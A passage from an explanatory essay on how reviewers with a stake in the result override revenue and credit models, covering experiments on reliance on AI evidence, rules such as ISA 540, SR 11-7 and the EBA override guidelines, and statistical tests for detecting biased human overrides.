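When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they relied on the algorithm more for reporting than for selling. The aim of being objective may explain this, because in a further experiment people who were trying to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people who were trying to be accurate. Telling participants that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate made them rely more on the estate agent in both settings. It also made them rely more on the algorithm when deciding whether to sell, but the increase was much smaller when they were reporting. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that accountable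 people pay more attention to the chance of error and forgive errors less readily in an algorithm.

A finance director who has to defend a forecast to investors may therefore value a model partly because it looks objective. That could make her less likely to override a forecast just because it is unwelcome, but it could also give her an excuse to accept a welcome one without checking it. The experiment didn't vary whether the advice was welcome, so it didn't test which is more likely. It also involved valuing houses, which is very different from forecasting revenue.

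### Auditors and the tidier estimate

A company's auditor may not catch everything the reviewers let through, because auditors have stakes of their own and may trust evidence from a computer too little.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, by Commerford and colleagues, reports an experiment with 170 audit seniors. They examined a bank's provision for loan losses. Evidence from their own firm suggested that the provision was too low, which would overstate the bank's profit. Half learned that the evidence came from the firm's human specialists and half that it came from the firm's AI system, but the evidence was otherwise identical. The auditors then decided how much the bank should adjust the provision.

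The researchers also varied how the bank valued its collateral, the property that secured its loans. In one version, loan officers and credit analysts used their judgement and a variety of methods. In the other, more structured version, the bank applied detailed market data in the same way to every loan. Auditors thought the bank's evidence was better when its process was more structured, whoever produced the opposing evidence. But this led them to propose smaller adjustments when the opposing evidence came from the AI instead of the human specialists. When the process was less structured, they did not discount the AI's evidence.

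In this experiment, the bank had chosen the market data itself. A management team that wants low provisions could choose favourable data and then apply them consistently. Structure can be a good reason to trust an estimate, because it leaves less room for judgement, but it does not prevent this kind of selection. An auditor should therefore examine how management chose its inputs as well as how it used them.

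The experiment didn't vary the auditors' stakes, so it can't show whether fear of losing the client makes them discount an AI's evidence more. Auditors may dismiss that evidence more readily when accepting it would mean arguing with the client, but this is a guess.

### Legal and supervisory rules

The international auditing standard on accounting estimates, ISA 540 (Revised), requires auditors to consider whether management's judgements are signs of possible bias, even if each one is reasonable by itself. This describes the division head's two reviews well. Auditors must also look at how earlier estimates turned out. The standard covers figures in financial statements, such as loan-loss provisions, so it applies to an internal revenue forecast only when one of those figures depends on it.

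Bank supervisors look more closely at the process. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Under it, the regulator expects banks to document and justify *post-model adjustments*, which include overlays, and to have them reviewed. The European Central Bank's criticisms of overlays for credit losses suggest similar expectations.

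In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge" of models by objective, informed people. It said these people need the right incentives, including suitable pay and separation from the model's developers. It also told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. Newer guidance may have replaced it.

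The EU's AI Act is less useful here. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, override them and remain aware of automation bias. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers scoring individuals' creditworthiness, not forecasting a company's revenue, and these duties will not apply to the listed uses until December 2027. Awareness of automation bias also wouldn't solve the division head's problem, because she trusts the model too much only when she likes its forecast.

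Requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, mostly about public decisions in areas such as policing and welfare. Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift blame for a bad algorithm onto the employee who was supposed to oversee it.

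Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm, and then obtain public approval. A company has no equivalent of public approval, but head office could adopt the evidence requirement. Before treating the division head's signature as a safeguard, head office would need evidence that she catches errors in forecasts of $106m as often as in forecasts of $100m.

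## Checking the record of overrides for bias

That evidence has to come from a long record. Head office would learn very little from two quarters of the division head's reviews, but it can learn much more from a few hundred reviews across several divisions, if the company recorded the right information at the time.

### What to log

| Entry | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast, saved before anyone saw it | $100m | $106m |
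| Override, including zero | +$4m | 0 |
| Author, approver and time | Division head, finance colleague, Monday 10.40 | Division head, Monday 9.15 |
| Reason | Signed contract missing from the data, copy attached | None |
| Reviewer's stake on that date | Loses hiring budget below $104m | Loses hiring budget below $104m |
| Actual revenue | $104m | $102m |

The record also needs an entry for each review that leaves the forecast unchanged, or the summer forecast would never appear in it. Actual revenue has to cover the same business as the model's forecast. If the company sells part of the division after the forecast, someone has to adjust the actual revenue before comparing it with the forecast.

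The log should include the reviewer's stake at the time of each override, because it can change quickly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. A yearly note of their incentives would have missed this. Head office should also record the stake before anyone knows the result, so that nobody can decide afterwards which forecasts were unwelcome.

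Some banks already have to keep a log like this for credit ratings. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires banks that use their own rating models to document overrides and the people responsible, and to analyse how the loans whose ratings each person overrode perform. Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures*, banks should also store the size, reason and date of each override, set a maximum override rate for each model, and compare the model's performance before and after overrides.

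American rules are looser. In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes and, where the model relies heavily on expert judgement, using the comparison to evaluate that judgement. But the guidance excludes generative AI, and supervisors will not criticise banks merely for not following the guidance.

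### Two hundred forecasts

Suppose a company has 20 divisions like the one in the example, each with ten quarterly forecasts and a hiring budget that depends on reaching $104m. Half of the model's 200 forecasts were unwelcome. The division heads raised 60 of the 100 unwelcome forecasts, by $6m on average, and lowered 15 of the 100 welcome ones, by $4m on average. They left the other 125 unchanged.

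They therefore overrode 60% of unwelcome forecasts and 15% of welcome ones. Dividing this gap by its standard error gives a z-score, which shows how easily chance could have produced it. The overall override rate is 75 out of 200, or 37.5%, so:

z = (0.60 − 0.15) ÷ √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 6.6

If the true rates were equal, a z-score above 2 would be unusual and one of 6.6 almost impossible, provided the 200 cases are independent.

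The division heads clearly treat low forecasts differently from high ones, but they may be right to. If the model misses new contracts more often than it counts orders twice, its low forecasts need more correction than its high ones. Honest optimism could also explain the difference.

### Comparing the overrides with the results

The actual results help to show whether the overrides were justified. In the table, the signed errors are averages in $m.

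| Forecasts | Number | Signed error before review | Average override | Signed error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome, raised | 60 | −1 | +6 | +5 |
| Unwelcome, left alone | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Welcome, lowered | 15 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Welcome, left alone | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

When the division heads raised a forecast, on average they added $6m and revenue came in only $1m above the model's figure. Their changes therefore turned forecasts that were $1m too low into ones that were $5m too high.

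If private information had justified the increases, revenue would have averaged $6m above the model's forecasts, and the increases would have moved the signed error for those 60 forecasts from −$6m to zero. The list of overrides would show the same gap of 60% against 15% whether or not the increases were justified.

The 15 reductions were right on average, which suggests that the division heads lowered a welcome forecast only when they had good evidence but raised an unwelcome one on much weaker evidence. Comparing the two kinds of override is more informative than examining the increases alone, because reviewers who were simply bad at estimating should have overshot in both directions.

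Revenue moved by about a sixth of the average increase, compared with 87% of the override at the spare-parts chain. So the increases contained some information but were far too large. In a question to the EBA, a bank described a similar test for credit ratings. If borrowers default less often than the model predicted but more often than the overridden ratings imply, the overrides have distorted the ratings.

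This is evidence of directional bias, but sincere optimism could have caused it as easily as the hiring budgets.

### Errors missed in welcome forecasts

The 85 welcome forecasts that nobody changed could still contain mistakes, even though their average signed error is zero. If ten of them each included a duplicate order worth $4m, the average error would rise by less than $0.5m. If the model's misses have a standard deviation of $6m, an average over 85 forecasts varies by about $0.65m through chance alone, so the duplicates could easily go unnoticed.

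A better check is to have someone with no stake in the outcome review a random sample of welcome and unwelcome forecasts again. The second reviewer lists every error that the first could have found with the data she had that day. He shouldn't know the actual results, because they would make some errors look more obvious than they were.

Suppose he finds that the division heads corrected 18 of 20 errors that made a forecast too low, but only 5 of 20 that made one too high. The z-score for this gap is about 4.2. The model making more errors in one direction can't explain the gap, because the test compares the share of each kind that the division heads corrected.

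The person checking the record can find only what was in the data, so he would miss a cancellation that a customer mentioned by phone and nobody entered. The company can look for such omissions by measuring how long news takes to reach the system. If contracts arrive two days after the customer signs but cancellations arrive 19 days after the customer gives notice, somebody may be holding back bad news.

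### Forecasts clustered just above $104m

Nothing about the business makes revenue of $104.5m much more likely than $103.5m. A cluster of reviewed forecasts just above the threshold is therefore suspicious, especially if the model's own forecasts don't cluster there.

| Forecast | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| $103m to just under $104m | 12 | 4 |
| $104m to just under $105m | 11 | 45 |

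If each of the 49 reviewed forecasts were equally likely to fall in either band, a split at least this lopsided towards the upper band would occur less than once in a billion times.

Head office can run this test before any results arrive. The test can also detect division heads who raise some forecasts to $104m and lower others to it. But people like round numbers, so a threshold of $105m might attract forecasts even if reviewers had no stake in it. Moving the threshold helps to distinguish the two causes, because a cluster caused by the stake should move with it, as the loan officers' repeated attempts did when the European bank changed its cut-off.

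### When the record misleads

#### Too few cases, or the same people many times

A single division head rarely makes enough overrides for head office to tell whether she is biased. If the errors in the forecasts she raises have a standard deviation of $6m, head office would need about 12 increases to have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of $5m. If she raises three forecasts in every ten quarters, that would take ten years.

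If all 20 division heads are unbiased and each is tested separately, with a 5% chance of flagging an unbiased reviewer, the chance of flagging at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Pooling the divisions gives more data, but ten reviews by one person are not ten independent cases. Suppose half of the division heads had only unwelcome forecasts and the other half had only welcome ones. If each person's decisions had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the z-score would fall from 6.6 to about 3.4. If every division head either always overrode or never did, there would be only 20 independent cases, and the z-score would fall to about 2.1. When each person has had both kinds of forecast, a simple remedy is to calculate one gap per person and test the average of those gaps.

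The results of different overrides can also be linked. A recession could reduce revenue in every division in the same quarter and make many sensible increases to forecasts look inflated. The record should therefore cover both good and bad periods.

#### A biased model

A reviewer isn't responsible for an error she inherited from the model, so the test has to compare the forecasts before and after review. If the model's forecast is $5m too high and she leaves it unchanged, that error doesn't show that she inflated the forecast, although she may have missed something.

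A biased model can also make a biased reviewer look good. Suppose the model is always $5m too low, and she adds $6m to every unwelcome forecast without checking anything. Her adjusted forecasts are only $1m too high, so forecast value added is positive. Her bias shows when the company corrects the model and her forecasts become $6m too high. It is better to estimate the model's average error from older data and remove it from the model's forecasts before judging the overrides.

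#### A manager who makes her forecast come true

A division head can influence revenue as well as forecast it. Suppose she adds $6m to the model's forecast with no evidence, then closes half of the gap by offering discounts and persuading customers to order early. Revenue averages $3m above the model's forecast, so her guess looks half right.

Some of this effort may be useful to the company. But if she has only brought orders forward, revenue will be lower next quarter, so head office should check that quarter's sales and the prices customers paid. Conversely, if an unwelcome forecast stands and head office cuts hiring, the cut may reduce revenue and make the model look more accurate than it was.

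### Costs that justify a cautious forecast

A forecast that is wrong on average may still be the best one to use if errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. For example, overestimating revenue may force a treasurer to borrow at short notice, while underestimating it only leaves some cash idle.

Let u be the cost of each $1m by which a forecast is too low, and v the cost of each $1m by which it is too high. Raising the forecast slightly saves u when revenue turns out higher and costs v when it turns out lower. The best forecast is where these balance:

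v × P(revenue below forecast) = u × P(revenue above forecast)

P(revenue below forecast) = u ÷ (u + v)

If overestimates cost the treasurer three times as much as underestimates, his forecast should be too high only a quarter of the time. With expected revenue of $100m and a standard deviation of $6m, he should forecast about $96m. His average signed error would then be about −$4m even though he had done nothing wrong.

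*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) works out how much worse a forecaster would have to consider errors in one direction than the other for a series of forecasts to be rational, instead of assuming that both are equally bad. The method doesn't require knowing how the forecaster produced the forecasts. A companion paper, *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005), shows that standard tests have little ability to distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers errors in one direction worse.

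The same reasoning applies to the invented record. If errors in the 60 raised forecasts follow a normal distribution with a mean of +$5m and a standard deviation of $6m, about 80% of those forecasts were too high. The division heads acted as if underestimating revenue by $1m were four times as bad as overestimating it by $1m.

Head office then has to check whether the ratio of four to one matches the company's own costs. If the company loses about as much from idle staff as from missed sales, the ratio probably reflects the division heads' interests. A forecaster who is cautious for the company's sake should also shift every forecast, but the forecasts that the division heads left alone were right on average. Those forecasts imply a ratio of about one to one, so no single ratio fits the whole record.

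The company can avoid much of this argument by asking for the most likely revenue and building caution into the decision, for example with a larger credit line. Banks have less freedom because the EBA wants them to limit overrides that lower a risk estimate but not those that raise it. As a result, even an unbiased bank's recorded overrides may be cautious on balance.

### Judges who override an algorithm

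The most careful method for judging overrides comes from a study of bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

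This gap is close to the one in the invented record and just as inconclusive, because a judge might agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest but want to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

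The difficulty is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Their method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants below a given risk score. Plot each judge's release rate for this group against the share of those released who missed court or were rearrested, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how the whole group would have behaved.
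2. Repeat this for other risk scores, to find how the algorithm would have performed at each release rate.
3. Compare the judges with the algorithm, allowing for luck in each judge's results.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. The standard error of the 90% estimate is about 6 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this estimate is less precise. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points.

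The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, but seem to have made better use of information it lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to overreact to dramatic events. After a defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more of the other low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

The 90% figure should not be applied to finance. These judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, whereas a division head may have known her customers for years. The study also measured the judges' skill rather than the effect of having a stake, so a judge could do badly without wanting any particular outcome.

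If a bank assigned loan applications to officers at random, it could compare each officer's default rate with the model's at the same approval rate. A company forecasting revenue has an easier task, because it sees the actual result whatever the reviewer decided. It can subtract the reviewers' average bias from their forecasts and check whether the corrected forecasts are more accurate than the model's.

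In the invented record, subtracting $1.5m from every reviewed forecast corrects for the division heads' general tendency to forecast high. If each increase was exactly $6m and each reduction exactly $4m, the average squared error after this correction would still be 3.75 higher than the model's. The division heads therefore also chose the wrong forecasts to raise, or raised them by the wrong amounts.

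The study also shows how hard it is to assess one person. The judges had an average of about 600 cases each, yet Angelova and colleagues considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. They could still show that differences between judges were real. They split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. A company with thousands of product forecasts could run the same check on its reviewers.

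### Responding to a biased record

#### Comparing reviewers with and without a stake

Before changing anyone's right to override forecasts, head office should find out whether the reviewers' stake explains the pattern in their overrides. It could give some of the forecasts to reviewers with no stake, but they would also know less about the business, so a difference between the groups could come from either the stake or the knowledge.

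A cleaner comparison would keep the same reviewers but remove their stake. Head office could choose ten of the 20 divisions at random and guarantee their hiring budgets for a year, whatever they forecast. The heads of these divisions would still have the same knowledge and, at least at first, the same optimism. If their average override fell from $1.5m to about zero while the others' didn't, the budget would be the likely cause. A year gives only 40 forecasts in each group, barely enough to detect a difference of that size.

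#### Counting only part of an override

If past increases were six times too large, head office could count only a sixth of each new one:

Corrected forecast = M + O ÷ 6

A $6m increase would then add $1m to the forecast. The fraction is uncertain because the 60 increases are consistent with any value from about zero to 0.4. The formula would count only $0.7m of a signed $4m contract, so it should apply only to increases that have no supporting documents. The reductions in this record were accurate, so reductions should count in full.

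Reviewers will probably adapt. Once a division head knows the formula, she can ask for $24m to get $4m. A claim that large would be hard to defend, but she could ask for $12m and get $2m. Head office would have to keep re-estimating the fraction, and each time this would put anyone who still reported honestly at a disadvantage.

#### Taking away the right to override

In *Rating Override*, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tells banks to limit how far and how many times they override a borrower's rating. Under the EBA guidelines, a bank must take adequate measures if it exceeds its maximum override rate, and should improve the model if the number of overrides is high.

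For the invented company, the simplest response is to enforce the rule that every increase needs a document. Head office can do this without deciding which division heads are biased, and it keeps the reductions and documented increases, which are the most useful part of the review. Taking away all of one division head's override rights needs much stronger evidence, and should probably be temporary, with a date for checking her record again.

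Reviewers can also adapt to the tests. They can even out their override rates by making trivial changes to forecasts they like, so head office should look at the size of changes as well as their number. They can avoid the cluster by submitting $105.3m instead of $104m. If it becomes difficult to raise forecasts, they may try to influence the data or the analyst before the model runs, which might be detectable only from a log of model runs.

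An honest reviewer may respond to tighter rules by no longer overriding anything, because every change puts her name on a list. The override rate would fall and the clusters would disappear, but the forecast would still omit the spring contract. Head office should keep re-reviewing a random sample of forecasts after it tightens the rules, because the override log alone can't show whether reviewers have become more careful or have stopped checking the forecasts.
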